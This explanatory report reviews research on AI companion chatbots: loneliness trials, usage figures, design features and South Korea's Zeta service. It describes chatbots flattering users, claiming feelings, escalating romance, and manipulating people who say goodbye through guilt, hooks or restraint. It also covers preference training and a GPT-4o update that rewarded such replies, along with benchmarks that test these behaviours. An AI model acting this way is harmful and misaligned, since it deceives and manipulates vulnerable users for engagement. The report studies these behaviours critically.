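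Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who responded.

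Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. So ChatGPT may leave some people a little lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a person, even if they feel no attachment to it.

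The study has several weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. They were paid $80 to give it up for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day, which probably explains why 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The trial also admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and those who wouldn't give up ChatGPT for that amount may matter most for the study of dependence. Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

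### A year with Character.AI

None of these trials lasted long enough to follow a relationship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Of the 331 who had continued, 173 had described companionship as part of their use in the first survey, and 217 did in the second. People who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship and confide in it later, even after accounting for how much they had already done so.

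Those with heavier use at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatting displaces human company. In their model, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity was 0.17 below average in time with others, and each standard deviation of such time went with 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human company:

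−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

That association is very small, and its causal direction is uncertain. Only the second survey measured time with others, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. A user who became depressed between the surveys might have stopped seeing friends and then chatted more. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second once the model included current use.

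Nearly two thirds of the original users were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but could not correct for differences they did not measure.

### How many people use AI as a companion?

Published figures range from three quarters of a population to less than one per cent. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) covers American adults who use the internet. Kirk and colleagues surveyed the British adults in their trial before it began. The teenage figures below come from a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers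 by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own chat logs.

| Group or data | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American teenagers | Have ever used an AI companion | About 75% |
| American teenagers | Use one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Young people in 16 countries | Have asked AI for advice | 68% |
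| Young people in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |
| American adults online | Have significant emotional or social involvement with AI | 27% |
| British adults | Used AI for company or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| British adults | Do so every week | 8% |
| British adults | Do so every day | 4% |
| Conversations with Claude | Seek emotional support or personal advice, or are for company | 2.9% |
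| Messages to ChatGPT | Concern relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
| People using ChatGPT in a given week | Show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it | 0.15% |

Much of the variation in estimates comes from how often someone must use AI for company or support to be counted. A third of British adults had done so at least once in a year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. Estimates also depend on the kind of program. Of those who had used AI this way, 68 per cent had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and apparently only 5 per cent had used an app made for companionship. Counting only people who used a dedicated app would put the share at less than 2 per cent of British adults.

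The companies' figures look low partly because they mostly count messages or conversations rather than people. If 100 people each send ChatGPT 50 messages a week, and one of each person's messages is about a relationship, only 2 per cent of the messages are about relationships even though everyone has sent one. Even the smallest share in the table, 0.15 per cent, is 1.5 million people out of a billion weekly users. OpenAI used software to estimate that share from what people typed, so the estimate would miss anyone who was attached but didn't show it.

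Most of the third of young people who have used AI as a companion also have a strong friendship in person. In the Gallup survey, 93 per cent of young people had at least one such friendship. Even if all of the other 7 per cent had used a companion, nearly four out of five companion users would still have a friend in person. However, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the rest.

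### Three explanations for the link with loneliness

The link between loneliness and chatbot use in the Gallup survey could arise because lonely people seek out chatbots, because chatbots make people lonelier, or because something else leads to both.

Lonely people very likely seek out companion chatbots. Replika's student users were much lonelier than most people, and many users say that their loneliness came first. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, because researchers can check which change came earlier. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article by the maker of a self-help app, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. In that study, lonelier people later turned to chatbots more, and people who used chatbots socially later became lonelier. On this evidence, loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other.

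Only an experiment can show that chatbots cause harm. The abstention trial is the best evidence that they do, since people randomly assigned to stop using AI became less lonely. But if every minute with AI added to loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, and Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, which might mean that the habit of asking ChatGPT first matters more than the time spent using it. The Replika trial found no increase in loneliness, and in the British trial, making the model warmer did not harm social health. If companion chatbots increase loneliness within a month, the average effect is probably small. The effect could still be large for a few people, or take longer to appear.

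The hardest explanation to rule out is that something else causes both loneliness and chatbot use. A young man who loses his job may become lonelier and also have more time to talk to a chatbot. Depression, a break-up or a move to a new city could have the same effect. Age may also contribute, because Kirk and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely to use AI for company, and young adults tend to report more loneliness than the middle-aged. But age can explain little of the link in the Gallup survey, where everyone was between 15 and 22. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, but not for a lost job or an illness during the year. The finding about heavy ChatGPT users in the MIT and OpenAI trial has the same limitation.

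Researchers could separate these explanations better by repeating the abstention trial with daily users of Replika or Character.AI. The change in their loneliness after stopping would show whether the app had been easing it or making it worse. Participants would need support during the trial, given how Replika's users reacted when they lost their companions in 2023, and the most dependent might refuse to take part however much they were paid.

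## Which design features strengthen attachment

A company decides how its chatbot talks and when it contacts users, but it can't control whether they lose a job or go through a break-up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the effects of AI companions seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. Researchers have tested some design features in randomised trials and others hardly at all.

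### Claims to have feelings

Companion chatbots often say they are happy, lonely or in love. This suggests to users that the bond goes both ways, and may give them someone to look after. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people said their companions often expressed needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

The best evidence comes from the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the warm versions of the chatbot expressed emotions. On 100-point scales, people who used them felt 10 points more connected and understood than people who used the cold versions. They also rated the chatbot 14 points closer to a friend than a tool. After four weeks they were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, although most participants still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a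 month later. The warm versions also joked more and showed more interest in the user, so it is unclear how much the claims of feeling contributed.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21 per cent of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot claimed sentience.

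These are correlations in a small group that the researchers chose because something had gone wrong. Romantic talk may prolong a conversation, or people may become romantic in conversations they already want to continue.

A chatbot's claims to have feelings can also hurt users who don't believe them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a case in which a chatbot's claims to be "real" made the user wish it were, and knowing that it wasn't then distressed them.

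### Memory

Companies usually give a chatbot memory by storing facts or summaries from earlier chats and adding the relevant ones to the model's input before it replies. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory moved people only 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, about a fifth of the effect of warmth. This is surprising, since it would be hard to stay close to a friend who forgot everything each night.

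Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 when it had access to earlier chats and 33 when it didn't. But participants whose chatbot lacked this feature still rated the warm versions 13 points higher than the cold ones for being tailored to them, so a warm manner can apparently make people feel known. Memory may matter more after a year than after 20 short conversations, but nobody has run a trial that long.

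People who already use companions care about memory, as the Korean students' complaints about Iruda showed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, describes users repeatedly reminding a chatbot of experiences that mattered to them, which it calls a form of emotional labour. A poor memory could therefore strengthen some bonds, if people value what they have worked to maintain. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) valued continuity but also described chatbots bringing up parts of their past when this was unwelcome.

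### Messages sent first

An unprompted message from a companion chatbot can bring back a user who wasn't thinking about it, and can look like a sign that the chatbot missed them. In 2025 Meta was testing such messages from the chatbots people create with its AI Studio software. According to guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project should "improve re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reported that Meta let a bot write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and let it send only one follow-up.

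Knowing the commercial motive may not protect people from becoming attached. One person interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said some of her companion's messages might partly be the platform nudging her to chat, but she had still come to feel that its sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations.

The evidence that these messages strengthen attachment is weak, because the trials described so far did not vary whether the chatbot wrote first. A company could test this by switching the messages off for a random half of its users, but it would need to measure how users felt as well as how often they returned.

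### Voice and appearance

Neither of the two chatbot voices that Fang and colleagues tested significantly changed loneliness or emotional dependence, although a voice adds tone and timing that might be expected to deepen a bond.

In an earlier analysis of the same trial, Phang and colleagues reported that people who started with high emotional dependence became less dependent with the expressive voice than with text. This is not very reassuring, because the researchers measured starting dependence at the end of the first week, when people had already used their assigned voice for days.

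There is even less evidence about faces and bodies. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that adds an animated figure to an existing voice service without changing the voice or replies. Researchers could use it to randomise the figure alone, but they have not yet tested the figure's effect. Iruda's pictures may have influenced how users treated it, but no experiment separated their effect from that of its flirtatious messages.

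### Flattery

Sycophancy was common in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, where 37.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages gave grand significance to the user or their ideas. One message told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Conversations tended to continue longer after such messages.

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. An agreeable chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, so constant agreement may strengthen attachment partly by making friends seem less understanding. For example, a chatbot can readily agree that a user's sister was unfair, while a friend who knows the sister may be more reluctant.

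### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when people try to end a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot and about 12 per cent of conversations with two newer chatbots. The share could exceed half in very long conversations, so a chatbot's response to a farewell mostly affects its most engaged users.

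The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, playing a human user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
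| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies said that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some users may want a possessive character, and grabbing someone's arm may be part of a story. It is unclear whether the company, the character's creator or the model's training produced these replies. But the simulated user had not asked for this behavior, and the replies came after only four exchanges.

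To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how much they would want to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

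| Companion's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

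All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye. The hint about one more thing worked best, producing about 16 times as many messages as the plain goodbye by these averages (the paper's figure is up to 14 times) and 82 more seconds of chat. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

People who got the hint stayed because they were curious, and the more forceful replies made people angry, so some wrote back to object. Neither group stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each tactic. In 75 per cent the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. One person whose companion had tried to restrain them offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

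The forceful replies could drive users away. The wish to stop using the app rose by 28 points when the companion grabbed the user and by 24 when it said it needed them. The hint had no detectable downside, so companies have the most reason to use it. But the plain goodbye it was compared with in the second experiment was curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), so the hint may have looked better than it would have beside a friendly farewell.

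These experiments measured how much longer people stayed after saying goodbye, not how attached they were. The participants had just met the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have needed to leave. The researchers did not find that guilt kept them there. Guilt might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, like the Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting theirs.

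### How training can favour clinging replies

A chatbot can learn to cling even if no developer wants it to. Many companies use preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies people choose when they see alternatives. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts their choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

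If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100 per cent. The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores.

Suppose a user says they are going to bed. Reply A says that the companion will be lonely and asks them to stay a little, and reply B wishes them good night. If people choose the clinging reply 60 per cent of the time, the difference in scores is

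r_A − r_B = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41.

Training now favours clinging, though nobody asked for it. How strongly it does so depends on a penalty, β, that developers commonly add to stop the chatbot drifting too far from its original behaviour. If A and B were the only possible replies, ideal training would give

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(0.41 / β).

Suppose the chatbot originally clung in 10 per cent of farewells, which is odds of 1 to 9. The share rises to about 14 per cent with a strong penalty of β = 1, and to about 87 per cent with a weak one of β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a 60 per cent majority can produce a chatbot that clings in most farewells, including those with the 40 per cent who preferred a simple good night.

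The score also doesn't record why people chose a reply. A measure like XiaoIce's average number of turns might lead a company to count further messages as approval. The company would then reward replies that hint at one more thing, even though people stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Companies can also collect choices from users themselves, as Scatter Lab does for its later service, Zeta.

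Another problem is that people usually compare replies within a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that their warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, and concluded that the kind of short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot later. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which models trained to earn positive feedback from users learned targeted manipulation to get it, which standard tests might not detect.

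### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

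The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, three days after the release began, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

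This case shows that training a model on users' approval can make it worse for them, and that a trial that measures the same approval may miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about attachment because OpenAI described flattery and agreement, not clinging. The company also changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause.

### Testing models for companion-like behaviour

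Researchers have since built benchmarks, or standard sets of test conversations, to measure such behaviour. To build *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship to identify user behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 user messages, each showing one of 31 such behaviours.

Another model, Qwen-3, checked replies from Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet for four traits that encourage companionship: flattery or agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and isolating the user from other people. It also checked for four traits that set boundaries, such as directing the user to other people or declining to act human. All four tested models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 by the most and Phi-4 by the least. Claude was the most likely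 to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they described loneliness or distress. o3-mini set more in those cases.

Kaffee and colleagues had one judge assess one reply to each message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses their categories but takes the majority verdict of three judges, who all disagreed in about 1.6 per cent of cases. But a single reply can't show whether a model gives in when a user insists.

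*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in conversations of up to six turns. A model playing a teenager or an adult pressed the chatbot to misbehave, and another model judged the result. In the section on emotional dependence, the chatbots avoided harmful behaviour in only 35 per cent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60 per cent.

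The test used 60 conversations per behaviour across the ten models. The models avoided inviting the user to come back or keep talking in just one of the 60. They avoided using pet names in 8, encouraging isolation in 14 and flattering the user excessively in 22. They claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user more often with teenagers than with adults, but the 10-percentage-point difference is only 3 conversations out of 30.

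In one conversation, a simulated user complained about unwanted advice from their sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed it, it described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", but still said it lacked human empathy.

Outside experts agreed with the judge in 83 per cent of the conversations they reviewed. However, the judge (GPT-5.6 Luna) and the simulated user (Claude Sonnet 5) were both among the ten models tested. Experts rated the pressure on the chatbot as significant or extreme in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled, so the scores probably overstate how often these models misbehave with ordinary users.

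Another benchmark, *CompanionBench* (2026), distinguishes real support from only a warm tone, in Chinese and English, and finds that models built for role-play rank near the bottom. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance in close relationships. The answers show how a model talks about closeness, not how attached its users become.

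None of these scores measures a real user's attachment. A benchmark that counts affectionate phrases would rate the warmest version in the British trial as the riskiest, although people grew more attached to a moderately warm one. These tests covered general models, so they provide little evidence about an app that gives the same model a romantic persona.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

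The most common remedy is to regularly remind users that the chatbot is not human, which some laws now require. The main argument for these reminders is that people can forget it. All 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had treated the chatbot as sentient, and the British trial found that a warm chatbot can shift beliefs within a month.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika's forum, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on reminders that users are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. According to WisPolitics, Laestadius said it would be a mistake to assume that reminders greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk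 to it in private.

They also think reminders could hurt isolated people. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they have nobody else may find it painful to hear again that nobody is there. WUWM also reports a concern that people may disclose more intimate things when reminded that no human is listening, though a chatbot doesn't offer the confidentiality of a doctor or lawyer.

This objection is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than a trial. The two researchers themselves call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026). Laestadius also told The Independent that researchers need to learn when to pause reminders.

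A reminder that a chatbot isn't human could also take away some comfort if it changed the user's mind. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people more easily feel loved by a chatbot if they believe it has feelings, although the same belief may make human company seem less necessary. These objections apply to repeated, unprompted notices and don't justify lying when someone sincerely asks a chatbot whether it is human.

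### Breaks, cooler wording and boundaries

Break reminders and time limits, such as Character.AI's temporary cap for users under 18, are meant to shorten long sessions. Heavy users tend to be lonelier and more dependent, but it is unclear whether cutting their hours would help. A sudden cut-off can also cause distress. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had a panic attack when the site was unavailable. A break that the user can postpone seems safer but will be easier to ignore.

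The evidence for less human-like wording is stronger. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, cold versions produced less attachment without being less helpful, and people found them slightly more engaging as the weeks passed. But 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Warmth also has short-term value, as the American experiments on loneliness showed. Because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, a company that only toned down its most effusive chatbot could make people more attached to it.

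A company can keep its chatbot warm while setting boundaries, for example by having it encourage other friendships and never claim to need the user. Models differed widely in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' tests, which suggests that developers can influence how a chatbot behaves. On social relationships, the best model avoided harmful behaviour in 83 per cent of conversations and the worst in 17 per cent. Researchers have not yet tested whether such boundaries make users less dependent. A suggestion to see a friend may sound like a rejection to users who have no friends, though it may help others.

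Letting people leave when they say goodbye is the boundary with the most direct evidence. Flourish's replies to 200 farewells contained no manipulation, and people in the experiment who received a plain goodbye typically left within seconds. Judging by the experiment's averages, a company that adopts this boundary loses at most a minute or two of chat per farewell.

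## Zeta, Scatter Lab's later character-chat service

Scatter Lab's next service, Zeta, lets people talk and act out stories with characters that users invent, whereas Iruda gave every user the same friend. DigitalToday dates Zeta's launch to April 2024. Jie (2025), in *Gen Z picks Zeta*, instead reports an open beta in April 2023, after SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile network, had invested 15 billion won (about $10 million).

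### From one friend to a million characters

Scatter Lab expected people to enjoy a slightly wider choice of characters, product lead Jung Ji-su says in The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens*, a Korea Herald report from September 2025. Users instead wanted to play the leading role in a continuing story, and to create the characters too. By the time of the report, Zeta had a million characters. Jie gives 190,000 for late May 2025, so either the number grew fivefold in about four months or the two figures count different things, such as public characters and all characters.

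To make a character, a user chooses a name, personality and interests, describes the rest in ordinary language, and has the app draw a picture. The app can also illustrate a scene with one tap and read a character's lines aloud in a synthetic voice. According to ZDNet Korea, in September 2026 Scatter Lab added a "visual novel" mode in which expressions and backgrounds change with the conversation and the AI introduces new characters.

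Many popular characters are familiar types from Korean web novels, such as a school bully who insults the user, a cold and possessive gang boss, or a doomed romantic hero. If a user tells the hero that the AI will be reset, he insists that "the memory of loving you will remain". This would be an ordinary tragic line in a novel, but the person reading it on Zeta may be about to stop using the app, like the Replika user whose companion "began to cry" when they said they would delete it.

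### A model trained on users' choices

Zeta runs on Spotlight, a small language model that Scatter Lab built itself instead of paying for a large one from OpenAI or Google. The app often shows users two possible replies to choose from. The company uses their choices to retrain the model, which then produces new replies for users to choose between. Jung calls this a "data flywheel". It is a form of preference training in which users judge the replies during their own stories.

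"Accuracy is not the point," Jung told The Korea Herald. A false statement may be a problem for ChatGPT, but on Zeta unpredictability is part of the fun, and the aim is for replies to feel emotionally engaging. That aim is sensible for fiction, where a character such as a gang boss doesn't need to be right about history, but less so when a user asks something in earnest without leaving the story. The most dramatic reply could be the worst one for a teenager who asks a character whether life is worth living and may want a serious answer.

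The choices probably also come disproportionately from the heaviest users. If Zeta offers pairs of replies at a steady rate, someone who chats for four hours a day makes eight times as many choices as someone who chats for half an hour. The model would then learn mostly from the people who already find Zeta hardest to stop using. Scatter Lab could correct for this by giving each user equal weight, but Jung doesn't describe doing so. Momentary choices also don't reliably predict what people will like later, as the British trial of warm and cold chatbots found.

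Zeta became profitable in the second quarter of 2025, with revenue of 5.2 billion won and an operating profit of 900 million won, according to Jie. In the first quarter of 2026 it ranked third worldwide in revenue among companion apps, and Japan had overtaken South Korea as its largest source of downloads.

### How many people use Zeta, and for how long

Most figures for Zeta come from two Korean market-research services, Mobile Index and Wiseapp. Mobile Index's recent user numbers appear in Lee Na-yeon's *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발* (2026), and its figures for hours of use appear in Financial News' *My Favorite Is AI* (2026). The February 2026 figure comes from National Assembly member Lee Ju-hee, as Seo (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*.

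| Period | Who gave the figure | Users or hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Mobile Index | Nearly 1 million users, averaging 2 hours 46 minutes a day |
| August 2025 | Scatter Lab | About 900,000 monthly users |
| October 2025 | Wiseapp | 73.6 million hours in total, compared with 48.3 million for ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | Lee Ju-hee | 110 million hours in total, over twice ChatGPT's |
| January to June 2026 | Mobile Index | 1.29 million monthly users on average |
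| August 2026 | Mobile Index | 923,956 teenage users, 58.3% of the monthly total |

The last row implies about 1.58 million monthly users in all. The number of teenagers had grown by 29 per cent since January.

Published user counts for Zeta differ partly because the service grew and partly because sources count different groups of people. Jie's figure of 3.9 million for May 2025 counts everyone who had ever signed up, including people who tried Zeta once and left. According to the same article, Zeta reached 2 million users worldwide within a year, while Mobile Index's monthly figures cover only South Korea. App counts can also miss people who only use Zeta's website, which had over a million monthly visitors by the end of 2025. Adding app and website users together would count many people twice, because the group that used both grew fastest in early 2026.

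The hours are harder to reconcile. In August 2026, users in their teens or younger averaged over 47 hours and those in their twenties over 61. Together, these two groups account for roughly 66 million hours. To reach February's 110 million, the remaining 18 per cent of users would have had to average about five hours a day. People may have used Zeta less in August, but more likely the sources measure time differently.

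Zeta is also easy to overlook in rankings of AI apps because Mobile Index classes it as a dating and chat app. Mobile Index's August ranking of AI apps put PolyBuzz first for time per user, at 13.5 hours a month, but teenage Zeta users spent more than three times as long on Zeta.

Zeta's closest rival, Wrtn Technologies' Crack, has the same classification. Its characters also have set personalities, relationships and fictional worlds. It averaged 530,000 monthly users in the first half of 2026, and 47.8 per cent of its August users were teenagers. Users in their teens or younger spent over 24 hours on it that month, about half as long as on Zeta.

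### Whom a three-hour cap would bind

Both companies have promised to limit young people to three hours a day and 100,000 won (about $70) a month. Scatter Lab announced its limits in October 2026 and said it would introduce them in South Korea by the end of the year. They apply to users aged 19 or under, according to Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). Crack's limits will start in early 2027, and a guardian will be able to approve more time or spending.

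The average young Zeta user is well below the daily limit:

47 hours ÷ 31 days ≈ 1 hour 31 minutes a day.

Three hours a day adds up to 93 hours in August, almost twice the average. So at most about half of these users could have averaged three hours a day or more, and the real share is probably much smaller.

A student whose monthly use is average can still exceed the daily limit on some days. August 2026 had ten weekend days. A student who used Zeta for 4 hours 42 minutes on each of them, and never on a weekday, would also have spent 47 hours on it that month. The limit would cut that total by 17 hours.

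The cap would mainly affect the heaviest users. Suppose a tenth of young users chat for five hours a day, or 155 hours in August, and everyone else stays under three hours every day. The cap would reduce each heavy user's chat time by 62 hours that month, but total use by young people would fall by only about 13 per cent. That could be a good result if the heavy users are the ones most at risk. Jung said some devoted users had spent over 1,000 hours with a single character in eight months, an average of more than four hours a day.

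The limit would not apply to some heavy users. Users in their twenties, who averaged almost two hours a day in August, will have no limit. A teenager who reaches the limit on Zeta can switch to another chat service, such as Crack or PolyBuzz, and one who uses an adult's account may never reach it.

The spending limit will affect even fewer people, since it protects the occasional teenager who runs up a very large bill. Zeta's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was about 1,900 won per month for each of its roughly 900,000 monthly users, and the limit is about 50 times that.

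Young people themselves seldom ask for time limits. In March 2026 Green Umbrella, a Korean child welfare organisation, surveyed 3,300 people aged 14 and over about generative AI chatbots and asked which safeguard they most needed. These were the four answers that Lee Na-yeon reports:

| Safeguard most needed | Share |
|---|---|
| Limits on entering personal information | 39.7% |
| Blocking dangerous questions and answers | 28.9% |
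| Automatic referral to a counselling service in a crisis | 11.8% |
| Limits on time | 6.2% |

The other 94 per cent don't necessarily oppose time limits, since respondents were naming the safeguard they needed most. People whose chatbot use would be cut also have a reason not to choose limits. The survey covered chatbots in general, so many respondents may never have used Zeta. Still, the answers suggest that a company could introduce the cap without addressing young people's main concerns, the top one of which Scatter Lab had neglected with Iruda.

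About a third of the respondents had confided in a chatbot when they were struggling or depressed. About 6 per cent had asked about subjects such as self-harm, violence or sex, and on average 52 per cent of those had received an answer. The published figure doesn't show whether the answers were dangerous advice or helpline numbers.

Park Hyeong-bin, a professor of ethics education at Seoul National University of Education, worries that young people may outsource their emotional lives to AI. Park favours age-appropriate safety standards and teaching young people to use their own judgement, rather than banning them from using AI. ZDNet Korea reports that experts consider time spent chatting a poor measure of the risk on its own. A teenager may come to no harm from two hours of writing an adventure, but 20 minutes with a character who mocks their despair could do a great deal of harm.

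### Sexual content and two parliamentary summonses

In September 2025, Apple and Google listed Zeta as suitable for ages 12 and up. Scatter Lab said it barred children under 14 and applied its own stricter standard, similar to a film rating of 15 and over. It had introduced age verification and a separate mode for adults that August. When The Korea Herald tested the ordinary service, its reporter could easily steer a character into talk with sexual undertones, though the conversation never became explicit.

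Scatter Lab's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, admitted that the filters were imperfect and said no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion "conversations" a month. These must be single messages, since they average over 2,500 for each of Zeta's 900,000 monthly users. If half were replies from characters, a filter that missed one reply in 100,000 would still miss about 11,500 a month. Ha is right about the scale, but Scatter Lab chose to offer unscripted romance to teenagers at that scale.

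In its 2025 audit, the National Assembly's science and communications committee called Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, as a witness over Zeta's sexual and violent content. The hearing broke down before anyone could question him. The committee called him again for 12 October 2026, and the education committee wanted him to appear on 23 October. He missed both hearings, citing travel abroad, according to ZDNet Korea.

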